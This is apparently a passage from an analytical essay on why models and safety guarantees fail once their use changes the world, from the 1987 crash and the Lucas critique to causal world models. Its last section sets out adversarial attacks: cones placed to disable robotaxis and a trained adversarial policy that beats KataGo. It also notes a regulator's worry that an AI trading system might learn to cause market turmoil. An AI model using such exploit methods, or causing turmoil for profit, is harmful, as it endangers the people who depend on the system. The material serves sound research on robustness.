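Insurers knew that they couldn't sell so many shares quickly on the stock exchange without moving prices, but they had come to believe that the futures market could absorb the sales. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". Portfolio insurance also helped to create the danger it was meant to protect against. Pension funds that had bought it invested more in shares during the boom because they expected to be able to get out. The amount insured more than quadrupled in 1987. Other traders could predict what the insurers still had to sell, and sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

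*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, that reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The paper lists other causes that made the crash worse, including record demands for collateral and trading systems so overloaded that investors didn't know whether their orders had gone through.

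The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, disagreed with the task force. Its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) rejects the "cascade theory", according to which insurers' sales of futures and other traders' sales of shares reinforced each other and drove prices down. The insurers' heaviest selling did not coincide with the sharpest falls in futures prices. A single group of mutual funds accounted for 34 per cent of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange in the first half hour of Monday. Prices also did not recover once the program trading had stopped, and a week later the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. The CFTC's staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

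The lack of recovery is good evidence that something other than the insurers lowered prices, but it doesn't explain why the fall took hours instead of weeks. The futures contract lost about 17 per cent in the last two hours of trading on Monday and regained all of it early on Tuesday, which is hard to explain by a change of mind about American companies. A shortage of buyers during heavy selling explains it better, although the Federal Reserve's promise of support before Tuesday's opening may have helped the rebound. The insurers probably made the fall faster and deeper, but they did not cause all of it, because London's market was already down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened.

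### Crowded trades in 1998 and 2007

Portfolio insurers followed similar formulas, but firms can also end up with similar positions by copying each other's successes. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bought assets that were slightly cheaper than very similar ones, which it bet against. For example, it bought older US government bonds and sold short the newest ones, which usually cost a little more. It profited when the two prices converged. Until then, it relied on them moving closely together, so that a gain on one would offset a loss on the other.

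As Danielsson and Shin describe it, LTCM did so well that other funds and the big investment banks copied it. Their purchases narrowed the price gaps and reduced everyone's profit. Calm markets also gave traders a false sense of security, so they borrowed more, which narrowed the gaps further. In July 1998 Salomon Brothers closed its own bond arbitrage desk, and as traders sold such positions, the price gaps widened. Lenders demanded more collateral from funds with the same trades, which forced those funds to sell as well. The gaps widened because so many traders had made the same bet that they would narrow.

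The rival explanation is bad luck. Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, the ones LTCM had bet against. Danielsson and Shin don't deny that an outside shock was needed, but argue that with so much borrowing and copying a small one would have been enough. They don't calculate how small. They have better evidence for a related episode that October. Many funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and when they rushed to repay, the dollar fell by about 15 per cent against the yen in one week but by less than 2 per cent against the German mark. Bad news about the American economy should have affected both rates, so the difference suggests that traders were closing the same position.

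In the week of 6 August 2007, some funds that picked shares by computer lost record amounts. According to Khandani and Lo, Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution with the standard deviation the bank had estimated, the chance of a fall that large on any day would be about 3 in 10¹³⁸. It's far more likely that the estimate didn't apply that week.

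Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011) they simulated portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares. They also simulated a simple strategy that earns money by providing liquidity, which means buying what others are rushing to sell and selling what they are rushing to buy. This strategy was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. They inferred that funds with similar portfolios had sold them in a hurry, and that firms that would normally have taken the other side began withdrawing on 8 August. They dated one sale to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. A fund's risk model would have been based on years in which its rivals were not all selling at once. Khandani and Lo call their explanation a conjecture. It fits the timing well,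 but nobody outside the funds can say who sold first or why.

### Mortgage defaults and the Gaussian copula

Before 2008, banks sold slices of large pools of loans. The holders of the safest slice lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, so its value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Many banks and rating agencies estimated that likelihood with the Gaussian copula, a formula that the mathematician David Li applied to credit in 2000.

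In the model's simplest form, each borrower has a score of √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z and defaults if the score falls below a cutoff. M stands for conditions that affect every borrower, such as the economy, and Z for the borrower's own luck. Both follow standard normal distributions. The correlation ρ determines how much M matters.

Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5 per cent chance of default, and a slice of the pool loses money only if more than 20 per cent of the loans default. With ρ at 0.1, the slice has about a 0.4 per cent chance of a loss. With ρ at 0.3, the chance is 4.3 per cent, and it rises to 15 per cent if each loan's chance of default also doubles to 10 per cent. The slice is very safe only if ρ and the default rate are both low.

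Modellers estimated the default rate and the correlation between defaults from past data, and the sale of mortgage-backed slices helped keep that data reassuring. Investors' money paid for more mortgages, which supported house prices. While prices were rising, borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance instead of defaulting. When prices fell across the United States, borrowers lost those options at the same time, and both the default rate and the correlation rose.

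This is the weakest of the four cases against a model. Lenders also made loans to people who couldn't repay, issuers paid the agencies that rated their slices, and banks borrowed heavily to hold them. Anyone using the formula could have entered 0.3 instead of 0.1. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who had worked with the formula at banks and found that many had known its weaknesses well.

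### Models that make themselves true or false

In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie argues that using a financial model can make markets more like the model, which he calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less like it, which he calls counterperformativity. A model that makes markets more like itself resembles the performatively stable predictors described earlier, because it fits the data that its own use produces.

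His main example is the Black–Scholes formula, which calculates an option's price from the share's price, its volatility (how much that price fluctuates), the terms of the option and the interest rate. All of these except volatility are known, so one can use the formula to work out the volatility that an option's market price implies. If the formula is right, options on the same index with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever price they let the holder buy or sell at.

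The Black-Scholes formula appeared in 1973, and at first option prices in Chicago often differed from it. Traders then began using it to find underpriced and overpriced options, and their trading brought prices closer to the formula. By the mid-1980s, index options implied nearly the same volatility at every strike price. Since the crash of 1987, options that protect against a large fall have implied a higher volatility than the others. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* notes that risk managers changed how they valued options after the crash.

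MacKenzie argues that traders made the formula more accurate by comparing prices with it. He also argues that portfolio insurers used it to plan their sales, and that those sales contributed to a sudden fall of a kind the formula assumes can't happen.

Critics doubt the first half of this story. Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb argue that traders priced options by rules of thumb that were older than the formula and never really depended on it. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss hold that a theory can't make itself true unless it already describes something real, so option prices moved towards the formula because it was roughly right. Trading also became cheaper over the same years, which would have brought prices closer to the formula even if few traders had used it. Option prices alone can't settle this, because all of these explanations predict that prices would move closer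 to the formula before 1987. The break after the crash is better evidence that the formula's assumptions failed, but it shows that the formula's users caused the failure only if the insurers made the crash worse.

### Trading by algorithm

Automated trading programs can form the same loop without a common risk limit. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within a short part of an afternoon. *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) describes how this could have happened, based on the official report. An investment firm's program had a large number of securities to sell and was set to sell faster when trading volume was high. High-frequency traders bought the securities and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster still. The program's designers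 had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb the sales, but the program's own sales were producing the volume. The paper presents this as a possible course of events, whether or not the official report turns out to be right.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern about newer AI systems in April 2025, warning that firms which rely on similar AI models or data could take similar positions and all sell at once under stress. It also considered that a trading system might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee did not point to a market crash that AI had caused, and its evidence was mainly about how many firms use AI and for what. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 per cent of the AI uses that British financial firms reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The Financial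 Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed correlated trading among the risks of AI in 2024. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use the technology.

To detect the danger, supervisors would need to know how much firms' positions overlap and how much each firm would have to sell if prices fell. Counting AI models would not be enough, because firms can end up with the same trades without sharing software, as the funds that copied LTCM did.

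## Which models stay valid when the system's own policy changes the world?

The banks in the previous section used data from years when they were not all selling at once to estimate how far prices could fall. A government makes a similar mistake if it predicts the effect of a new policy from records made under the old one. Economists have asked since at least the 1940s which relationships in such records still hold after a policy changes. Their answer and later work on causal models help show which parts of a world model can still support a guarantee after the system has changed its surroundings.

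### Inflation and unemployment

Suppose that a country's unemployment rate, in per cent, obeys this formula:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than people expect, firms mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own products and hire more workers. For many years people expect 2 per cent inflation, while actual inflation varies between 0 and 4 per cent. Statisticians who have no data on expectations fit a line to the records and get unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation, which matches every year exactly. According to this line, 6 per cent inflation brings 4 per cent unemployment, and the government decides the trade-off is worthwhile.

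The table shows what happens if people correct half of their error about inflation each year.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment, from the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |

Once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment is back at 6 per cent. A one-year trial would have confirmed the old line. If the government then returns inflation to 2 per cent, unemployment rises to 8 per cent, although the old line predicts 6. To hold unemployment at 4 per cent permanently, the government would have to keep inflation four points above what people expect. If they expect last year's rate, inflation would have to be 6, 10, 14 per cent and so on in successive years.

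The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the large economic models of his day had this fault. Their equations describe people's behavior, which depends partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations. He concluded that simulations with such models could provide "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies". Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were good, but pointed out that forecasters kept them good by refitting the equations often and adjusting them after recent errors. Forecasters also seldom used the data from 1929 to 1946, which should have sharpened their estimates if the equations had really stayed the same.

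Lucas credited much of the argument to earlier economists, among them Jacob Marschak. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo gave an example that suits the automated car. On a flat, dry road one can measure precisely how a car's top speed depends on the throttle, but the relationship fails if the road or a part of the engine changes. Haavelmo called a relationship "autonomous" to the degree that it continues to hold under such changes. Marschak (1953) added that whether one needs to know the underlying structure depends on the decision. A monopolist whose tax rate never changes can find the most profitable output from records of past outputs and profits, but those records are not enough if the tax is about to change.

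Lucas's investment example shows how large the error can be. A tax credit lowers the price of new machines while it lasts. Firms that believe the credit is permanent buy more machines because they have become cheaper to own. If firms expect it to end next year, they also hurry to buy before the price rises. With interest at 14 per cent and machines losing 15 per cent of their value a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that is always temporary would raise the stock of machines firms want about seven times as much as switching on a permanent one. The ratio is about 4.5 for a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. He expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller because firms take time to adjust.

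### Modelling what does not change with policy

The remedy is to model whatever stays the same when policy changes and derive people's behaviour from it. In the unemployment example, the statisticians should fit the formula that includes expectations and add a description of how people form those expectations. Lucas wrote the parameters of behaviour as a function θ(λ) of the parameters λ of the policy rule, so changing the rule changes the predicted behaviour. Someone comparing two policies then has to state each as a rule that people can learn. Lucas thought economists could not forecast the effects of unannounced, improvised decisions.

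The coefficient of 0.5 in the example may also depend on policy, so it is not obvious where to stop. In Lucas's model, a producer sees the price of its product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. If prices of individual products vary much more than the general price level, the producer attributes most of the rise to demand. The share it attributes to demand is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around its expected value. The share is 80 per cent when σ² is a quarter of τ², and 20 per cent when σ² is four times τ². A government that keeps surprising people raises σ². If σ² rose from the first value to the second, the coefficient would fall in proportion to the share, from 0.5 to about 0.125, and a four-point surprise would lower unemployment by half a point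 instead of two.

Economists could apply the remedy to existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, takes two such models and simulates different rates of money growth while people's expectations respond to the policy. But Lucas's remedy may be open to his own critique, according to an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. If economists compare two rules so that the government can switch, people who forecast well should already be allowing for the switch. With Lucas's tax credit, for example, firms that know the credit may return invest less while it is off than they would if it could never return. Grossman proposes also modelling how governments choose policy.

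### How often the critique matters

In the United States, unemployment averaged 4.5 per cent in 1965 and consumer prices rose by 1.6 per cent. In 1975 the figures were 8.5 and 9.1 per cent. No fixed trade-off between unemployment and inflation fits both years. A change in how people formed expectations could explain this, but many Keynesian economists attributed most of the rise in both to other causes, such as the steep increase in oil prices between those years.

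Formal tests have mostly failed to find the effect. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995) searched the economics literature and found virtually no evidence that the critique applied in practice. The usual test checks whether an equation's coefficients moved at the same time as a known change in policy. Jesper Lindé (2001) replied that this test is weak. He simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, and the test often missed it in samples as short as the real ones. The lack of evidence is therefore compatible both with a small effect and with an effect that a few decades of data can't reveal.

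Models built according to the remedy have not always been more stable. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable over time than older ones that used only past data. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez (2007) tested whether "deep" parameters, which are supposed to describe tastes and technology and so be unaffected by policy, really stay constant. They found that the parameters for how often firms change their prices drifted with inflation. This is plausible because a firm that reviews its prices once a year when inflation is 2 per cent will probably do so more often at 10 per cent. A parameter can therefore be called deep only for the range of policies under which it has been observed to stay constant.

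### Correlations and mechanisms

Work on causal models makes the distinction between relationships that survive a change and those that don't precise. A causal model consists of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. One can draw it as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the automated car, a small graph might have four arrows:

- rain → wipers
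- rain → road friction
- road friction → stopping distance
- speed → stopping distance

Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of trips, and the wipers run on every rainy trip and on 5 per cent of dry trips. At 10 metres a second, the car needs about 7.3 metres to stop on a dry road and 12.7 on a wet one. The average stopping distance at that speed is 11.8 metres when the wipers are on and 7.3 metres when they are off. A program that learns from these records will predict stopping distance fairly well from whether the wipers are on, but switching them off in the rain doesn't shorten the stopping distance.

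An intervention, written do(X = x), forces a variable to take a value regardless of its usual causes. In a causal Bayesian network, the type of model that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For the car this is

P(rain) × P(speed) × P(wipers | rain) × P(friction | rain) × P(stopping distance | friction, speed)

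The intervention do(wipers = on) removes the factor for the wipers and leaves the others unchanged. The average stopping distance at 10 metres a second is then 8.4 metres, the same as under do(wipers = off). The correlation between wipers and stopping distance came from the rain, and the intervention cuts the arrow from rain to wipers. The old relationship between inflation and unemployment failed for a similar reason, since it held only while the old policy kept expectations unchanged.

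*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same error in reinforcement learning. A system pulls a lever that opens a door, which earns a reward and also switches on a light. A system that ignores causes is likely to conclude that the light also produces the reward, and to choose its actions as though it could control the light.

### Finding mechanisms from varied data

A graph like the one above is easy to draw for braking but hard for most other things. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen (2016) proposed invariant causal prediction, a method for finding the direct causes of a variable by comparing data from several environments. It relies on the fact that a mechanism stays the same when something else in the graph changes.

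Suppose the car's engineers have records from several cities and want to know what determines stopping distance. The method tries every set of candidate causes and asks whether one formula, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors, fits all the cities. The wipers alone fail. In a city where it rains on 5 per cent of trips, more of the trips with wipers on are dry, and the average stopping distance on such trips is 10.1 metres instead of 11.8. Friction and speed together pass, since the physics of braking is the same everywhere. (In logarithms the relationship is even linear, as the original method requires.)

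Several sets can pass. Friction and speed still pass when the wipers are added, and rain and speed also pass if rain makes every city's roads equally slippery. The method therefore returns only the variables that belong to every passing set, which here leaves just speed. If one city has resurfaced its roads so that they grip better when wet, rain and speed no longer pass, and the method returns friction and speed. The differences between environments limit which causes the method can identify, but it guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, that every variable it returns is a direct cause.

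The guarantee holds only if no unrecorded factor affects both the stopping distance and one of the candidates, and if the mechanism under study is the same in every environment. If mechanics in one city fit inferior brake pads, no set of candidates passes and the method returns nothing, so the engineers at least know something is wrong. They get no such warning about a change that has not yet happened in any city.

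### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

Their proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a dispatcher program decides each morning whether to send the car out. A trip is worth 1 if the road isn't icy and −9 if it is, and staying in the garage is worth 0, so the program should send the car when the chance of ice is below 10 per cent. An outsider can find out what chance of ice the program's decisions imply as follows:

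1. The outsider tells the program that, with probability q, somebody will ice the road deliberately, and that otherwise the morning will be like any other. If the usual chance of ice is p, the chance is now q + (1 − q)p.
2. The outsider raises q until the program stops sending the car. If it decides optimally, this happens when q + (1 − q)p reaches 10 per cent.
3. If the decision flips at q = 8.2 per cent, p must be about 2 per cent.

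The outsider can then repeat the procedure after further interventions. If the program is told that the temperature will be forced below zero, the flip comes much earlier, which shows that frost causes ice. If it is told that somebody will make the thermometer show frost, the flip stays where it was, which shows that the reading doesn't cause ice. The theorem generalises this to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt measure an agent's imperfection by its regret δ, the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible. If the dispatcher's regret can be as high as 0.1 a trip, the flip can come anywhere between q = 7.1 and 9.2 per cent, and the outsider can only tell that p is between 0.9 and 3.1 per cent. In general, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from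 the recovered graph.

They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under such shifts. They tested the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The agent's regret must stay below δ under all "local" interventions on the variables, which set or transform a variable without reference to the others, and under random mixtures of these.
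- The best decision must depend on the state of the surroundings, since an agent that should always do the same thing reveals nothing by doing it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the outcome.
- The result holds for "almost all" problems, which excludes finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the expected result.

The third condition fits a dispatcher deciding whether to drive on ice, but excludes a car that changes how pedestrians behave. Richens and Everitt expected that this condition could be removed, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment. The theorem still assumes, rather than proves, that the agent copes with the shifts in question.

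### Do trained agents contain such models?

Most trained systems learn to pursue goals in one environment and meet few deliberate interventions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for them. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as input, and a goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent may fail somewhat more often than an ideal one: its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If it manages this for all goals up to length n, one can recover the probability P of each transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

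√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two ways of meeting a goal, such as making some manoeuvre work at most k times in n attempts or making it work more often than that. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows how often it can expect the manoeuvre to work. A 1970 theorem is often quoted as proving that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but under the theorem the "model" can be a policy that does the same thing in every state.

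For a transition that happens half the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. For one that happens 1 per cent of the time, the bound is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take n of about 22,000. If the rare transition is a pedestrian stepping in front of the car, an agent can satisfy the condition for long sequences of goals and still be badly wrong about how often it happens. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, but these are usually the important ones for a safety guarantee.

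One experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and its rules never changed.

Later papers relax the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, and weakens the requirement for general ability. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses average regret instead of worst-case regret. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems give the agent a label for the task or shift it faces. A car gets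 no such label when the neighbourhood's pedestrians become bolder. An agent without the label has to work out its situation from its memory of what has happened so far.

The theorem about goals also guarantees less than the one about shifts. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A car could know exactly which states follow its actions and still not know whether rain causes the wipers to run or the wipers cause the rain. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model at all, and we can't recover even a partial model from their choices.

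The evidence is mixed for systems trained on human data. Richens and Everitt describe a network of the type used for language models that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether its model of the game was coherent, while one trained on human championship games did not. A likely reason is that random games reach positions that good players avoid. The paper concludes that language models mostly have world models only in a weak sense, meaning that one can read the state of the world from their internal activity. Recordings of careful human drivers resemble the championship games, because careful drivers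 seldom get into the situations that a verifier most needs to know about.

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents for safety work, including the kind of verification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. This would help where engineers can't write the model by hand. But the extracted model is accurate only if the agent's regret is low, and checking that requires either testing the agent under the conditions in question or already having a reliable model of them. The theorem is more useful in reverse, when engineers know that the agent's model is wrong. If they find that a car's decisions treat the wipers as a cause of long stopping distances, they can conclude that some intervention will make the car perform badly, and look for that intervention before it occurs in use.

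### Learning a system's effect from its own records

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when a company can use records of its past deployments to learn how its system changes its surroundings. They consider cases where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features it is based on. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

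Suppose that a borrower's true risk of default, in per cent, is 2 × debt + 0.5 × predicted risk, with debt in arbitrary units. The lender's model predicts 4 × debt. For a borrower with a debt of 5, it predicts a 20 per cent risk, and the true risk is 2 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 per cent. The model is therefore performatively stable, and its predictions match the lender's records. At least three explanations fit those records equally well. The table shows what each implies if the lender switches to a model that predicts 2 × debt, which is 10 per cent for this borrower.

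| Explanation of the risk of default | Under the old model | Under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × debt (predictions have no effect) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 × debt + 0.5 × prediction (true) | 20% | 15% |
| Equal to the prediction (predictions do everything) | 20% | 10% |

More data like this won't help, because the old model always gave the same prediction to borrowers with the same debt. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that one can't identify the effect from a deterministic predictor's records without further assumptions. If the lender ignores the effect and relies on the first explanation, its error for each borrower is the strength of the effect times the gap between the two models' predictions, here 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

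They find three situations in which the records do reveal the effect:

- **The predictions are partly random.** If the lender adds noise, some borrowers with a debt of 5 get a prediction of 18 per cent and others 22. The first group defaults at a rate of 19 per cent and the second at 21, so each point in the prediction adds half a point of risk.
- **The prediction formula is more complicated than the direct effect.** If the model predicts 4 × debt + 0.2 × debt², and the lender knows that debt itself affects default in a straight line, any bend in the default rate must come from the prediction. The bend in the outcome is half as large as the bend in the prediction, which again gives 0.5.
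- **The predictions fall into classes.** If the lender only labels people "high" or "low" risk, the default rate jumps at the cutoff between the classes, while the direct effect of debt changes smoothly. The jump measures the effect of the label.

The last two make assumptions about the form of the effects that the records can't confirm. All three require the lender to have stored each prediction with its outcome, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets rarely include predictions.

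Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated the effect of predictions on income using US census data. When the predictions came from a deterministic linear model, a program that used the stored predictions learned an explanation like the one in the last row of the table, and so did worse than a program that ignored them. With even slight noise in the predictions, the program that used them recovered the true relationship, and its errors under a new model were about as low as if it had trained on that model's own data. The errors became larger and more variable as the new model moved further from the old one. The researchers therefore advise changing a model in small steps and learning from each.

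The conditions are hard to meet outside lending, and a lender would have to assign interest rates partly at random. The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features, so it doesn't cover applicants who raise their scores to qualify, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect another. Pedestrians learn about an automated car by watching it stop for others, so one brave pedestrian may change how others on the street behave. The car's makers could instead vary its driving between neighbourhoods, within limits that are safe for all of them, and compare the streets after several months. They would then learn how pedestrians respond to those driving styles over that period.

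### What a verifier can rely on

With a causal model, a verifier's proof can cover changes that have never happened, provided the model represents them as interventions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses causal models to plan for systems that observe only part of their surroundings. It treats each distributional shift as an intervention on the model, so engineers can evaluate a policy under a shift they specify, or have the system track how likely each possible shift is.

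For the car, the model would add an arrow showing that the car's record of yielding affects pedestrians' trust in it, another showing that this trust affects how close to the car they step out, and a sensor that reports road friction.

| Change | What it does to the model | Does a proof from the old model still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A wet winter | Changes how often it rains | Yes, if the proof covers wet roads |
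| The makers lower the car's top speed | Sets a variable in the model | Yes |
| A lorry spills oil | Sets friction to a low value | Yes, if the proof covers friction that low |
| Pedestrians come to trust the car | Changes how they step out | Only if trust is a variable in the model |
| An attacker sends the friction sensor false signals | Replaces the mechanism that produces the reading | Only if the model lets the reading differ from the true friction |

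In the last two rows the mechanism itself changes, so a model that treats it as fixed gives the wrong answer however well it fits the old data. The modellers can always respond as Lucas did, by adding the cause of the change as a new variable. But they then need a mechanism for that variable, and that mechanism may also change, as the frequency of price changes did with inflation. The regress ends at a mechanism that doesn't respond to what anyone knows or wants. Braking is a good candidate, because a tyre grips a wet road the same way whether or not pedestrians trust the car. Trust doesn't rest on such a mechanism. Pedestrians may learn from a newspaper report, a change in the law or another company's car, none of which appears in the makers' records.

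An attacker makes the problem harder, because the interventions in a causal model normally come from a list the modellers drew up, and an attacker looks for one that isn't on it. The modellers can let the sensor reading take any value, whatever the true friction. A proof under that assumption holds against every false signal to that sensor, but it probably requires the car to drive as though every road were icy.

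## How do adversaries create the conditions a guarantee excludes?

An attacker can sometimes defeat a guarantee by changing the real surroundings, without falsifying any sensor reading. For instance, the attacker might put an object where a car's engineers never expected one.

Suppose the engineers find that one trip in a million involves a situation their proof doesn't cover, and accept the risk. That figure assumes nobody is trying to cause the situation. If an attacker causes it on one trip in ten thousand, the car meets it about a hundred times as often as the engineers allowed for. On the trips the attacker picks, it happens every time, which makes it a million times as common. The bound cε from the first section limits the error rate when no situation becomes more than c times as common. With ε at one in a million and c at a million, it only limits the error rate to 100 per cent. Ordinary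 tests don't reliably show what the car would do either, since a million of them have a 37 per cent chance of never including the situation.

Engineers who want a guarantee against attackers therefore need a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can change and what that would take. For the car, they might assume that a person on foot who is willing to spend a few minutes and perhaps pay a fine can place objects on the street and stand in the way, but can't alter the software. The guarantee then has to hold for everything such a person could do, however unlikely. Testing alone rarely supports such a claim because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

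### Cones on the bonnet

In July 2023, Waymo and Cruise were seeking to expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. Safe Street Rebel, an activist group that opposed the expansion, published a video showing how to disable the cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. KQED described two masked people setting a cone on a driverless car, which flashed its side lights orange and stayed where it was. A Mission Local reporter who joined the group one night explained that both companies' cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency.

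The cone was real, and nothing suggests that the sensors misreported it. Stopping for cones makes sense if only road crews and emergency workers put them out. That assumption was a domain condition, even if nobody had written it down, and the activists needed only a cone to make it false. Because the cars in a fleet run much the same software, a trick that stops one will probably stop the others.

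The stopped cars hit nobody, so they met any specification that mentions only collisions, but stopped cars can do harm in other ways. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) describes robotaxis that got stuck in busy intersections and sometimes blocked first responders. The city's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving the cars since May 2022. Most of that period came before the cone campaign, so the count is evidence of trouble the cars caused without activists.

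Later interference was more violent. A crowd can trap a car that will not drive into people by surrounding it. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo car, broke its windows and set it on fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025, and Waymo suspended its service downtown.

### Legal moves against a superhuman Go program

The effort needed to find such weaknesses is hard to measure on a street. The board game Go is easier to study because an opponent can only place stones or pass, and the program always sees the whole board correctly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Under their threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's neural network on any position but can't see its weights, and KataGo doesn't change during the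 attack.

They trained an adversary as follows:

1. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as it begins to win.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a KataGo that didn't search ahead, by getting it to pass too early. It needed 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack against the corrected program, they got an adversary that steers KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group.

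This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

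The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. People can do the same. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a top professional beat anyone.

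The Go program KataGo had no formal guarantee, but its strength in ordinary games was the same kind of evidence as a million miles driven without a crash. That evidence covered positions that arise when both sides are trying to play well. Idealised versions of self-play, in which a program learns by playing itself, provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this result doesn't apply to KataGo's actual training.

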